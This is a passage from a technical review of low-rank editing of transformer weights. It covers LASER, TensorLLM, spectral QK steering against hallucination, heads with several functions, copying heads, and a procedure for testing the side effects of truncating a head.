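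Replacing the queries, keys and values with their low-rank versions did not substantially change the heads' direct effect on the answer. In a second test, the researchers kept the values at full rank, computed the heads' attention on one prompt and inserted it into a run on another. Low-rank attention moved the model towards the first prompt's answer as effectively as full-rank attention did.

The edit applied only to the four labels and the last token. It replaces everything outside the three directions with the average for a label, so using it at other positions would make ordinary words partly resemble answer labels, and the head might attend to them. The result shows that three directions are enough to choose between A, B, C and D once the head is already attending to the labels, but not that the head would work with rank-three weights.

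Changing the separators between the options or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. With random capitals such as O, E, B and P as labels, the low-rank attention recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions, but they were shorter, so the scores differed less and the softmax spread the attention more widely. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the three directions partly encode "Nth item in a list" and partly something specific to the letters A to D. Low-rank values worked poorly with new labels, as expected, since their subspace was built from four particular letters. The numbers 1 to 4 were not a useful test because the unedited model already performed poorly on them.

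DeepMind never released Chinchilla's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on the same heads. The closest later evidence comes from Franco and colleagues, who found that heads in Pythia-160M typically need one to four QK components to choose between two names. Their finding is consistent with the Chinchilla result and uses directions taken from the weights, but Pythia-160M is over 400 times smaller than Chinchilla and the task is different.

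### LASER and the feed-forward layers

The best-known gains come from much cruder edits, made with Sharma and colleagues' layer-selective rank reduction (LASER). Each edit truncates one whole weight matrix and is defined by the type of matrix, the layer, and the share ρ of the matrix's rank to keep. Sharma and colleagues try many combinations of these settings on 20% of a dataset, pick the most accurate, and test it on the other 80%.

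The first search tested cuts to all six types of matrix in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on short factual questions from the CounterFact dataset. The query, key, value and output matrices could lose most of their components with little damage, but the gains from cutting them were small. Cutting the feed-forward matrices did harm in early layers but helped from about layer 20 of 28. The best single edit kept 1% of the rank of a matrix in the last layer and raised accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0%. Combining cuts in several layers raised it to 29.2%.

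Sharma and colleagues then tested three models on eight datasets, and accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 model-dataset pairs. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 44.8% to 63.4% on a test of reasoning about what other people know. To save time, this larger search covered only feed-forward matrices, so all 24 winning edits are feed-forward edits. The finding that attention gains are small comes from one model and one dataset.

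How often the winning edits fall in late layers also varies between models. In Llama 2, all eight are in the last quarter of the layers, but in RoBERTa, a much smaller model that fills in missing words, five of the eight are in the first four layers.

The search also selected edits only for accuracy. On the task of predicting a person's gender from a short biography, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 97.5%, but its loss also rose, from 3.86 to 4.20. The scoring compares only the probabilities of "male" and "female", so an edit can raise accuracy while making both words less likely. The edits that helped with CounterFact raised GPT-J's perplexity on general text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, from 4.8 to about 5.0.

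#### A faster search

For GPT-J, a search over two matrices per layer and nine compression levels means testing 504 edits. Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, cut this down by using gradients to nominate a few matrices. If L is the loss and G is its gradient with respect to the matrix, the gradient with respect to one singular value is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma_i} = u_i^\top G\, v_i$$

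One backward pass on 100 examples gives G for every matrix. For each matrix, the method adds up the negative gradients among the twenty weakest components. It then tries different cuts on only the five matrices with the most negative totals, again with 100 examples. It also splits each matrix into up to 16 blocks of consecutive rows and truncates each block separately.

The paper's rule for reading the gradients looks backwards. It treats a large negative value as a reason to delete a component, but a negative derivative means that *increasing* σ_i would lower the loss. The rule may still find matrices that matter to the task, and the search tests every nominated matrix before choosing one, but the rule can miss the best matrix. On the gender task, gradient nomination without row blocks reached 81.0%, compared with 97.5% for the full search.

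On GPT-J, the complete method was about 52 times faster than LASER by the paper's count of model runs, and its accuracy was 0.95 points higher on average. It averaged about 2.3 points worse than LASER on seven of the eight datasets, so the whole accuracy gain came from the eighth, a test of reasoning about other people's knowledge, where accuracy rose from LASER's 38.3% to 62.2%. Gradients and row blocks contributed little to that rise, because the ordinary LASER search reached 62.6% on the same test once it compared edits on 100 random examples instead of the first fifth of the data. The accuracy gain, unlike the speed-up, therefore mostly reflects an unlucky validation set in the original study.

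Sreeram and colleagues searched only feed-forward matrices, though both of their ideas carry over to attention. A layer's query matrix stacks its heads in consecutive rows, so one block per head would truncate each head's query weights separately (though not its QK product). The gradient formula could also give a quick ranking of a single head's OV components. To a first approximation, deleting component i changes the loss by

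$$\Delta L \approx -\sigma_i\, u_i^\top G\, v_i$$

where G is now the gradient with respect to the OV matrix. This takes one backward pass, compared with 64 separate runs in GPT-2 small, but it becomes unreliable for strong components, whose removal is not a small change.

### Compressing all the heads in a layer together

Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *TensorLLM*, argue that LASER gained little from attention because it ignores the division into heads. Their method splits a layer's query, key, value and output weights by head and compresses them all in one calculation, a Tucker decomposition, which extends the SVD to arrays with more than two dimensions. If each piece is written as a d by h matrix B, with m standing for its type and i for its head, the result has the form

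$$B_m^{(i)} \approx P\, C_m^{(i)}\, T^\top$$

P holds a small set of stream directions and T a small set of internal directions. All heads in the layer share P and T, and only the small matrix C differs between them. This makes the edit closer to Song and colleagues' shared subspace than to truncating each head by its own SVD. It is also stricter in one respect, because the heads must read from and write to the same stream directions.

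The table shows accuracy in per cent. In "Professions", the model has to name a person's job from a biography, and in FEVER it has to judge whether a claim is true. The other two tasks consist of open-ended factual questions.

| Model and test | Unedited | LASER on one feed-forward matrix | TensorLLM on one layer's attention | TensorLLM plus feed-forward LASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, HotPotQA | 19.6 | 19.5 | 20.2 | 19.9 |
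| GPT-J, FEVER | 50.2 | 56.2 | 58.9 | 59.0 |
| GPT-J, Professions | 75.6 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 82.5 |
| GPT-J, WikidataQA | 51.8 | 65.9 | 68.8 | 68.2 |
| Llama 2, HotPotQA | 16.5 | 17.2 | 18.4 | 19.2 |
| Llama 2, FEVER | 59.3 | 64.5 | 66.8 | 66.4 |
| Llama 2, Professions | 85.0 | 86.7 | 86.6 | 87.1 |
| Llama 2, WikidataQA | 59.5 | 62.0 | 60.4 | 61.8 |

Attention edits can evidently produce gains about as large as those from feed-forward edits. Small differences between the columns mean little, because Gu and colleagues tested on the last 20% of each dataset, while the LASER figures come from Sharma and colleagues' 80% test sets. The unedited accuracies match Sharma and colleagues' exactly, so they probably come from the 80% test sets too.

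On WikidataQA, GPT-J improves by 14 points with the feed-forward edit, 17 with the attention edit and 16 with both. Either edit seems able to steer the model away from the same wrong answers, because the combined gain should be much larger if the two edits removed separate faults.

On these tasks too, accuracy can rise even when the edit damages the model. Llama 2's accuracy on HotPotQA rose by two points after the attention edit, but its loss went from 3.15 to 9.80, which means the geometric mean probability of the right token fell by a factor of more than 700. Accuracy doesn't reflect this drop because an answer counts as correct if the right words appear anywhere in the generated text.

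Gu and colleagues also compressed each type of weight in GPT-J separately. On FEVER, the value and output weights gave larger gains (to 55.9% and 56.1%) than the query and key weights (54.4% and 53.4%), and the same was true for professions. This fits the idea that changing what heads write is safer than changing where they attend, but the WikidataQA results don't. There, each of the four separate edits lowered accuracy by one to three points, while compressing everything together raised it by 17 points.

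### Removing the strongest QK components

Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026), in *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation*, made the opposite edit. They worked with vision-language models, which answer questions about images and write captions for them. These models sometimes mention objects that aren't in the picture but often appear in similar scenes, such as a fork beside a plate. The researchers suspected that a head's strongest QK components carry such expectations, so they weakened them:

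$$\sigma_i' = \begin{cases}(1-\alpha)\,\sigma_i & i \le k\\ \sigma_i & i > k\end{cases}$$

With α = 1, their default, the edit deletes the k strongest components and keeps all the rest. It applies to every head in the middle third of the layers. Because the heads in these models share keys, the edit changes only the query weights. The paper computes the new weights by least squares, but apart from a small term for numerical stability the solution is just a projection:

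$$W_Q' = W_Q\,(I - \alpha\, U_k U_k^\top)$$

This is the counterpart of the query-side truncation described earlier for models with shared keys, and it has the same limitation with rotary embeddings.

The main measure is CHAIR, which counts objects that a caption mentions but the image doesn't contain. The table gives the per-sentence score on 4,946 images, and a lower score is better.

| Model | k | Unedited | k random components deleted | k strongest deleted |
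|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3 | 31.44 | 31.33 | 28.56 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1 | 33.81 | 33.97 | 33.23 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3 | 34.14 | 34.00 | 33.81 |

The paper reports that the score fell by 4.0% on average, but most of that comes from Qwen, where it fell by 9%. It fell by less than 2% in InternVL3 and by 1% in Pixtral. The 95% confidence interval for Pixtral includes zero on this score, though not on the per-mention version. Tiwari and colleagues also chose k for each model using the same benchmark, which slightly favours the edited versions. The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from Qwen, where captions mentioned no fewer objects and deleting random components had almost no effect.

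The edit's effect depends heavily on which layers it is applied to. Editing Qwen's early layers, or all layers at once, destroyed the model's ability to write captions. The hallucination score fell to zero because the captions no longer mentioned any objects. Editing the late layers had no effect. The three strongest components hold as much as 36% of a QK matrix's energy in Qwen's early layers and 71% in Pixtral's, but much less in the middle layers, so an edit with the same k changes the matrix much less there.

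Deleting six components instead of three lowered Qwen's score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, from 51.6% to 47.1%. Setting α to 2, which reverses the sign of the three strongest components, lowered it to 43.8%. Even the default setting lowered Pixtral's score by 2.3 points.

The researchers also split each QK matrix into two parts:

$$W_{QK} = \tfrac{1}{2}(W_{QK} + W_{QK}^\top) + \tfrac{1}{2}(W_{QK} - W_{QK}^\top)$$

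The symmetric part gives two tokens the same score whichever one attends to the other, while the antisymmetric part reverses the score's sign when they swap roles. Weakening only the strongest directions of the symmetric part produced about two thirds of the reduction in Qwen, while weakening the antisymmetric part produced none. This suggests that the relevant components match similar content rather than encode a one-way relation.

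#### Choosing components by meaning

In another image study, *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) chose components by what the components represent. They decomposed the OV matrices of individual heads in CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space. Because the space is shared, they could compare the direction a component writes with the vectors of words and phrases. Their algorithm describes each direction as a weighted sum of a few phrases, favouring phrases that are related to one another. In the largest version they analysed, the strongest component of one head corresponds to shades of red, and that of another head corresponds to winter, with phrases such as "barren trees in winter".

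Without any training, Gentile and colleagues then strengthened some components and weakened others. They report that this made CLIP less dependent on misleading cues, suppressed unsafe content and improved classification. They also compared models before and after fine-tuning and found that training on a new task mostly changes how strongly a head uses its existing directions. If that holds more widely, the best strength for a component depends on the task.

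### Are the small components noise?

Sharma and colleagues explain LASER's gains as noise removal. On their account, a matrix can hold several conflicting answers to a question. The strong components push the output towards the right answer, but the weak ones push it towards others, and the result is a generic compromise such as "the".

Some of the researchers' evidence supports this. Before the edit, GPT-J's wrong answers to these questions were usually common words. When the researchers kept only the weak components, the model gave either common words or wrong answers of the right kind. For instance, when asked for the original language of the film *Hussar Ballad*, the model answered "Russian" with the strong components and "Portuguese" with the weak ones. The edit mostly recovered facts that appear rarely in the training data.

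Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, examined what the edit removes. Given "Madrid is located in", Pythia-1B assigned "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. After LASER, "the" fell to 0.027 and "Spain" rose to 0.300. But "the" is also a correct continuation, as in "Madrid is located in the centre of Spain". The edit removed correct and useful knowledge about which words follow "in", which the test doesn't measure. This also explains why perplexity got worse, since deleting random noise should have left it unchanged or improved it.

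The effect also appeared in a two-layer transformer trained on sequences in which a trigger token was followed half the time by a token copied from earlier in the text and half the time by a fixed generic token. The second feed-forward layer learned the generic association, while attention learned to find the token to copy. With that layer removed, the model gave the copied token a probability of about 0.98. In a version without feed-forward layers, the generic association occupied a single dimension of the attention value matrix, and truncation could filter it out if the generic token was rare enough in training. So the same kind of "noise" can exist in attention weights, at least in a toy model. The rarity condition suggests that a more common association would form a stronger component, which truncation would keep.

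Sharma and colleagues also set the smallest individual weights in GPT-J's late feed-forward matrices to zero, without using an SVD, and saw a similar improvement on CounterFact. Removing a layer completely could also work better than leaving it intact, although low-rank versions did better than either. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from reducing the influence of certain layers, and removing the weakest singular directions is only one way to do that.

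The noise explanation doesn't fit the attention results any better. In Chinchilla, the discarded directions were useless for choosing between A, B, C and D, but some of the information in them was needed when the labels changed. In GPT-J, compressing any one type of attention weight worsened performance on WikidataQA, which is hard to explain if each type contained its own removable noise. In Qwen, deleting the three strongest directions of the symmetric part of each QK matrix reduced hallucination, while deleting the three weakest had no measurable effect.

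A better explanation is that these edits change the balance between competing predictions. In the Madrid example, the logit of "the" started 1.8 above that of "Spain" and ended 2.4 below it, a shift of about 4.3. Any edit that produces such a shift will correct the answer, whether it deletes strong components or weak ones. The effect depends on which prediction the deleted components were supporting. LASER helps when a habit such as "in the" depends on the weak components of a feed-forward matrix, and weakening the top QK components should help when a habit such as "plates come with forks" depends on strong ones.

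Chen and colleagues' experiments support the first half of that account well, but the second half is less certain. When Tiwari and colleagues held the caption text fixed and compared the two versions of Qwen, the edit barely changed the log-probability of nouns for absent objects (−0.004) and lowered that of nouns for real objects more (−0.049), so it did not selectively suppress the wrong words. It did raise attention to the image by about 0.4 percentage points in each of the layers after the edited ones. They argue that this small shift adds up over a caption of some 200 tokens, which would also explain why results on short-answer tests hardly changed. They did not test this directly, but one could check whether the benefit grows with caption length.

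## Finding out what else the head was carrying

Several of the edits in the previous section raised a model's score on one task but made it worse at predicting ordinary text. Similarly, a truncated head may still copy repeated tokens perfectly after losing some other function that nobody measured. The weights show exactly which inputs the head can no longer use, but finding out what it used them for requires experiments.

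### What a truncated head can no longer read

After an OV truncation to rank k, the head's output for an input x is

$$W_{OV}'\,x = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i\, u_i\,(v_i^\top x)$$

where x is the attention-weighted average of the stream vectors. If x lies wholly in the deleted input directions, every dot product in the sum is zero and the head writes nothing, apart from any constant from its value bias. Truncating a head in GPT-2 small to rank 16 raises the number of stream dimensions it ignores from 704 to 752.

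Real inputs rarely lie wholly in the deleted directions, so truncation usually removes only part of an input. The head then stops distinguishing between inputs that differ only in that part. Suppose a head has two components with singular values 3 and 1. Inputs with coordinates (0.5, 2) and (0.5, −2) produce outputs (1.5, 2) and (1.5, −2). After truncation to rank one, both outputs are (1.5, 0). If the sign of the second coordinate marked a noun as singular or plural, the head would still pass on the noun but not whether it was singular or plural.

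After a QK truncation, if the current token lies wholly in the deleted query directions, the head averages over the whole text, as it would at k = 0. An earlier token that lies wholly in the deleted key directions scores zero, which can be high relative to the other scores. If twenty other positions score −5, that token gets 88% of the attention.

### Where the information can go missing

Truncation removes information from the head's output, but the same information may still be in the residual stream, and information in the stream may not affect the model's predictions. It helps to measure separately what is lost from the head's output, what is lost from the stream, and how the predictions change.

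Whether the residual stream loses any information depends on the other heads. A head copies information from an earlier position and leaves the original in place, so truncation deletes only the copy. Another head may make its own copy, or a later head may fetch the information from the source. But if the stream doesn't hold the information at any position, no later layer can use it. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, using SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They gave it a question about the language of France, then replaced its residual stream at one layer with the stream from a question about Australia's capital. The model answered "Canberra", and its output probabilities exactly matched those for the Australian question, whichever of the 30 layers they used. The keys and values that a model stores while generating text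 add no information, because the model computes them from the stream.

The model's behaviour is harder to predict. It may still give the right answer after truncation removes the information from the head, because other heads sometimes compensate. It may also do worse even though the information is still there, because a later layer now receives it at a different strength.

### One head with several functions

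*Beyond Components* gives a detailed picture of head 9.6 in GPT-2 small, one of the mover heads that copy a name in the task with John and Mary. Three of its QK components respond to quite different things:

| QK component, by strength | What it favours | Measured contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | The first token of the text | 20 to 25 times larger than for later tokens |
| 7th | Names over actions | +3.52 on average for names, −4.44 for actions |
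| 28th | Prominent names, often at first mention | 5.22 for the first "Kevin", 2.07 for the second |

Truncating this QK matrix to rank seven would keep the separation of names from actions but delete the component that picks out prominent names. At rank one, only the response to the first token would remain. These descriptions come from inspecting scores on a few tasks, and the paper says it does not fully establish the causal role of each direction.

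Functions and components also don't correspond one to one. When GPT-2 small has to predict a year later than one in the prompt, the third and 31st QK components of head 9.1 both attend mainly to that earlier year, so deleting one component at a time could understate the importance of each.

In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to describe the three strongest singular directions of every head in Llama 3.2-1B. In head 11.25, one pair of query and key directions responded to holidays and seasonal events, and another to places, as in "from" followed by a place name. When "pumpkin" came after "Halloween" in a text, the head attended from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween". To test the second component's function, they set its singular value to zero, which disrupted this link. Truncating the head to rank one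 would also delete that component. The deletion is better evidence of function than the descriptions. Cho and colleagues warn that automatic descriptions can sound plausible even for random directions, and that a singular direction need not have a single meaning.

The clearest example comes from a larger model. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined an early-layer head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had studied for its role in measuring line width. On ordinary text, the head turned out to do three unrelated things:

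- It attends from one line break to the previous one, which is the behaviour already known.
- It attends from the end of a split word to its beginning, as from "ability" to "interpret".
- It attends from the last three digits of a year to the leading 1, as from "776" to "1" in 1776.

Luger and colleagues recorded the head's queries, keys and outputs where it was most active, then looked at their main directions of variation. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets of recordings. A head can keep unrelated functions separate because it writes in many dimensions, so later layers can distinguish its outputs. This is also why a truncation could delete one function and leave another intact.

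The researchers also varied the year in a fixed prompt and found that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit their examples had not revealed. Collecting typical examples reveals a function but not its limits, so an editor should also test a range of inputs systematically.

Not every head separates so well. The recordings from a head that helps answer multiple-choice questions formed one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single general function, finding the content the model is about to repeat, and that this function may need a high rank. Truncating such a head would probably gradually weaken everything it does.

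Researchers knew of heads with several functions before these studies. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites "successor heads", which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also help with acronyms, copying and choosing a larger number.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Copying takes at least two forms. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish heads that copy the next token from heads that copy the meaning of a whole word. They looked for both in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B:

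1. They built prompts in which a string of random tokens appeared twice. A word of several tokens, such as "waxwing" (w, ax, wing), followed the string the first time.
2. They replaced the first half of each prompt with other random tokens, so that the model had nothing to copy.
3. They took one head's output at the end of the repeated string in the original prompt and inserted it at the same place in the altered one.
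4. If this raised the probability of "ax", the token after next, they counted the head as a concept copier. To find token copiers, they used random tokens instead of a word and measured the probability of the very next one.

Token copiers tend to attend to the next token, while concept copiers attend to the last token of the next word. A head might raise the probability of "ax" just by copying several tokens at once, but the strongest such effect on random tokens was at most a third of the strongest on real words.

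Feucht and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked heads with their averages on random documents. They tested the models on lists of ten words, with 1,024 prompts per task. In Llama 2 7B the two ablations had almost opposite effects:

| Task | Token copiers ablated | Concept copiers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Accuracy drops |
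| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |
| Rewrite words in capitals | Little change | Little change |

With 32 token copiers ablated, about 3% of its heads, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence that the unedited model repeated word for word. It changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and left out a phrase. Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B behaved similarly. Llama 3 8B turned a Python loop into a list comprehension, a more compact way to build a list. Ablating token copiers gave less clear results in Pythia.

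The repeated-token test described earlier therefore covers only one form of copying. Copying English words is an even worse check for side effects, because either group of heads can do it alone. An editor needs random tokens to test literal copying and a task such as translation or finding synonyms to test copying by meaning.

Some heads appear to have two functions. Head 11.2 in Llama 2 7B is the third-strongest token copier, but it also attends to the ends of words. The ablations removed whole heads in groups, so they don't show whether the two functions use different components of such a head. Truncating head 11.2 at several ranks and testing both functions at each rank would be a good way to find out.

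### Matches that are not exact

A head that copies one token at a time may still match tokens inexactly. In Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues found that induction heads in early layers often match identical tokens, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. Some match words with their translations or opposites. Others match items at the same position in two lists, or kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". The researchers give no count, so we don't know how common these heads are.

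In one poem, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main contribution on the query side comes from a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and on the key side from a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV matrix then copies the line break, as in a literal induction head.

All the looseness in this head's matching is in the QK matrix. An OV truncation that stops the head from copying would therefore affect both literal and rhyming matches, but a QK truncation could delete one kind and keep the other. A test on random tokens can't detect the loss of rhyming or translated matches, because random tokens contain rhymes and translations only by accident. The score might even improve if the deleted component had been producing accidental matches.

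An editor who chooses heads by their induction score may overlook the loosely matching ones altogether, for the same reason.

Induction can also be more specialised than the test suggests. He et al. approximated the attention layers of Pythia-160M with thousands of small units, each writing along a single direction. Some performed induction only for last names, abbreviations or Italian text. A head that lost one such category might still do well on random tokens. If names made up 2% of the test tokens, getting every name wrong would lower accuracy by only two points.

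In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) found something similar in head 5.5 of GPT-2 small. One piece of its query weights responds to names, and one piece of its key weights responds to tokens that follow names. Removing this pair suppressed the head's induction pattern on the prompts with two names. The key piece responds to a token after any name, not just after "John", so part of the matching must happen elsewhere.

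### One behaviour spread over several heads

Head 5.5's two pieces come from parameter decomposition. Like the SVD, this method splits weight matrices into rank-one pieces, but it learns them by training, with the aim that the model needs only a few of them on any given text. The pieces don't have to be orthogonal, there can be more of them than the matrix's rank, and a single piece can extend across every head in a layer.

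*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* used a method of this kind on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The model's main previous-token head, 1.1, gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and other heads in the same layer attend to it too. One query piece and one key piece, each active on more than 96% of tokens, produce this behaviour in several heads. Deleting the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them, while deleting any other query piece had no distinguishable effect.

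Head 1.1 also attends to punctuation, line breaks and other syntax boundaries, using the same query piece with a different key piece. Removing the query piece would therefore damage both functions, but removing only one key piece might spare the other function. A key-side projection is therefore worth trying when a query-side edit has too many side effects, although a head's singular directions may not match these pieces.

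These heads also show the slight tendency, mentioned in the first section, to read from distinct subspaces, so two heads that attend to the same place are not necessarily interchangeable. If truncation removes a direction from one head's OV matrix, the other heads may not carry that information at all.

It is uncertain how often behaviours spread over several heads. About a quarter of the units in He and colleagues' decomposition were spread this way, including one for predicting "you" that was split almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7 of Pythia-160M. Luger and colleagues suspect that behaviours do spread over heads, but they know of no confirmed case in a real language model where a behaviour makes sense only when several heads are viewed together. The "you" example is compatible with this, because each of its heads is recognisable as an induction head on its own.

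There is also some doubt about how well the method behind the previous-token result works in larger models. Cao and colleagues compared it with their own by deleting pieces chosen to change particular features. They divided the change in the target features by the change in all other features, then compared this ratio with the one from deleting the same number of random pieces:

| Matrix edited | Cao and colleagues' method, relative to random | Method of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, relative to random |
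|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, feed-forward input | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, feed-forward output | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, attention output | 6.7 | 0.9 |

These figures are for edits with a single target feature. A value of 1 means the edit was no more precise than a random one. The comparison doesn't overturn the previous-token result, because Cao and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method and the previous-token result rests on a direct ablation in a different model. Even their best edits in this table had a raw ratio of only 0.053, so far more of the measured change fell outside the target than on it.

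Truncating head 1.1 would remove only part of the model's previous-token behaviour, and perhaps also part of its tracking of punctuation. That is a reasonable way to learn what head 1.1 contributes, but an editor would have to find the directions behind previous-token behaviour in every head involved to remove it from the model.

### The measured cost of truncating widely

The harshest result on truncation comes from Qasim and colleagues, who first measured how many components each head's QK matrix needs to retain 90% of its energy. The average was 21.2 out of 64 in SmolLM2-135M and 20.0 out of 64 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which suggests plenty of room for truncation. They then reduced the rank of the key and value projections in both models and compared the output with the original:

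| Rank kept, out of 64 | Tokens that matched the original output | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100% | 0.0005 |
| 32 | 15% | 10.9 |
| Below 15 | 5 to 10% | Above 11 |

Keeping only the 32 strongest components ruined the output, even though they hold more than 95% of the energy. For scale, a uniform guess over 50,000 tokens has a divergence of at most 10.8 from any prediction.

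Part of the explanation is that energy is a squared quantity. If inputs spread evenly over all directions, losing 5% of the energy changes attention scores by about 22% of their typical size. For scores with a typical size of 10, that is a shift of 2.2, and a shift that large in the difference between two scores changes the ratio of their attention weights about ninefold. Qasim and colleagues' error bound also grows with the lengths of the two stream vectors, which the energy figure leaves out.

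The experiment truncated keys and values throughout the model, so errors from early layers fed into later ones, and the results don't isolate the damage from truncating one head. The energy figure describes the QK product, but the edit truncated the key and value projections, which discarded information that the QK spectrum doesn't describe. Token match also exaggerates the damage, because one changed word alters the input for every word after it. Divergence has the same weakness unless both models process identical text.

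Song and colleagues' milder result in GPT-2 small fits with this, because they edited only the keys and chose the subspace for the task they tested, whereas Qasim and colleagues tailored nothing to a particular task and judged the whole output. When He and colleagues gave the QK matrices in their approximation of attention fewer dimensions than the original heads have, the approximation also got markedly worse.

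A few heads may be safe to truncate heavily. Qasim and colleagues measured 136 QK matrices in Gemma 3 4B and found that 3 of them needed ten or fewer of their 256 components to capture 90% of their energy. One of these, in the first layer, needed only a single component. The researchers suggest limiting rank reduction to such heads, but energy alone would not show that the edit is harmless.

### A test procedure for side effects

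The procedure below works for a single head. Before starting, the editor needs a target test, such as repeated-token prediction, and a list of ranks to try.

1. **Find the passages most at risk.** Run the unedited model on a large sample of ordinary text. For an OV edit, compute the deleted part of the head's output at every position, which is (W_OV − W_OV′)x, and sort the positions by its length. Read the passages at the top of the list and look for what they have in common. For a QK edit, sort by how much the attention pattern changes.

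2. **Compare loss and output divergence on the same text.** Give both models identical text instead of letting them generate their own. At each position, calculate the change in loss and the divergence

$$D = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{p'(y)}$$

where p(y) and p′(y) are the probabilities that the original and edited models give to token y. The average loss can stay the same if some predictions improve while others get worse, but the divergence still registers both changes. Averages also hide rare functions. An edit that adds 3 to the loss on one token in a thousand raises the average by only 0.003, so report the worst 1% of positions separately.

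3. **Probe the head's output.** A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal vectors. Choose positions where the original head gives most of its attention to one token, and train separate linear probes for three properties of that token:

   - Its identity, among a few hundred possible tokens.
   - Its meaning, such as whether it names an animal or a country. Test on words that were not in the training set, so that the probe can't succeed by memorising tokens.
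   - Its position in the text, using the same tokens at every position.

A probe trained before the edit can fail afterward merely because the head's output has shrunk, so it is better to train new probes after the edit and compare their results with those of probes trained on shuffled labels. After an OV truncation, the output is a projection of the original output, so any apparent gain in linearly readable information is noise or a quirk of training.

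4. **Probe the residual stream.** Repeat the probes on the stream at the current position, just after the edited layer and again near the end of the model. Use prompts in which the current token gives no clue about the attended one. If accuracy falls in the head's output but not in the stream, the same information is reaching that position by another route. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

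5. **Run other tasks, including one that the head should not affect.** Choose only tasks that the unedited model does well.

| Task | What a drop suggests |
|---|---|
| Translations, synonyms or antonyms | The head was copying meanings |
| Rhymes, paired lists or kinship terms | The head was making inexact matches |
| Repeated sequences made only of names or numbers | The head has lost one category of token |
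| A task whose score doesn't change when the whole head is ablated | The edited head is interfering where the original had no effect |

The last row is the control. If removing the head completely does no harm but truncating it does, the truncated head must be doing something new, as when a QK edit activates an idle head.

6. **Plot target effect against side effect for every k.** Put the share of the target behaviour preserved on one axis and the average divergence on ordinary text on the other. Make similar plots for the worst 1% of positions and for each extra task. Add a curve for the same number of randomly chosen components, and a point for full ablation. If the aim is to weaken the target behaviour instead of preserving it, Cao and colleagues' measure gives a useful summary:

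$$S(k) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}(k)\,/\,\Delta_{\text{other}}(k)}{\Delta_{\text{target}}^{\text{random}}(k)\,/\,\Delta_{\text{other}}^{\text{random}}(k)}$$

Here Δ is the size of the change each edit causes. An edit with S(k) above 1 is more selective than a random one, but it can still do a lot of damage, so it helps to report the raw changes as well.

Suppose a head keeps 95% of its contribution to repeated-token prediction at rank 32 and 93% at rank 16, while the divergence on ordinary text rises from 0.01 to 0.08. On the plot, almost all of the change from rank 32 to rank 16 is a side effect, which the target test alone would miss. The passages from step 1 may show what the sixteen removed components were doing.

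## Ruling out other explanations for a measured effect

Deleting components also shrinks the head's output or flattens its attention, and the rest of the model reacts to the change. These side effects can make useless components look important or hide the loss of important ones. One or two extra runs are usually enough to check for each side effect.

### A smaller output

An OV truncation that retains half the energy of a head's output shortens it to about 71% of its usual length. One way to check whether the signal is merely too weak is to strengthen the truncated head, as suggested for repeated tokens. Another is to weaken the original: keep a copy of the head at full rank and multiply its output matrix by

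$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\text{average of } \|W_{OV}'\,x\|^2}{\text{average of } \|W_{OV}\,x\|^2}}$$

where x runs over the vectors the head reads in the test prompts. The copy writes in all its usual directions but is as weak, on average, as the truncated head. Suppose accuracy on repeated tokens is 95% with the original head, 60% with the truncated one and 90% with the scaled-down copy. Size then accounts for about 5 of the 35 lost points, and the rest depends on which directions are missing.

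Scaling the full head's output by a single factor matches only the average length of the truncated output. In the two-component example from the first section, truncation removed 92% of the output's energy at one position and 0.1% at another. If the result depends on a few positions like these, you can rescale the full head's output separately at each position while the model runs.

The final layer normalisation can also hide a loss. It divides the stream by a scale S, and removing part of the stream usually lowers S, which enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the resulting change in the right token's logit ℓ:

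$$\Delta\ell = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

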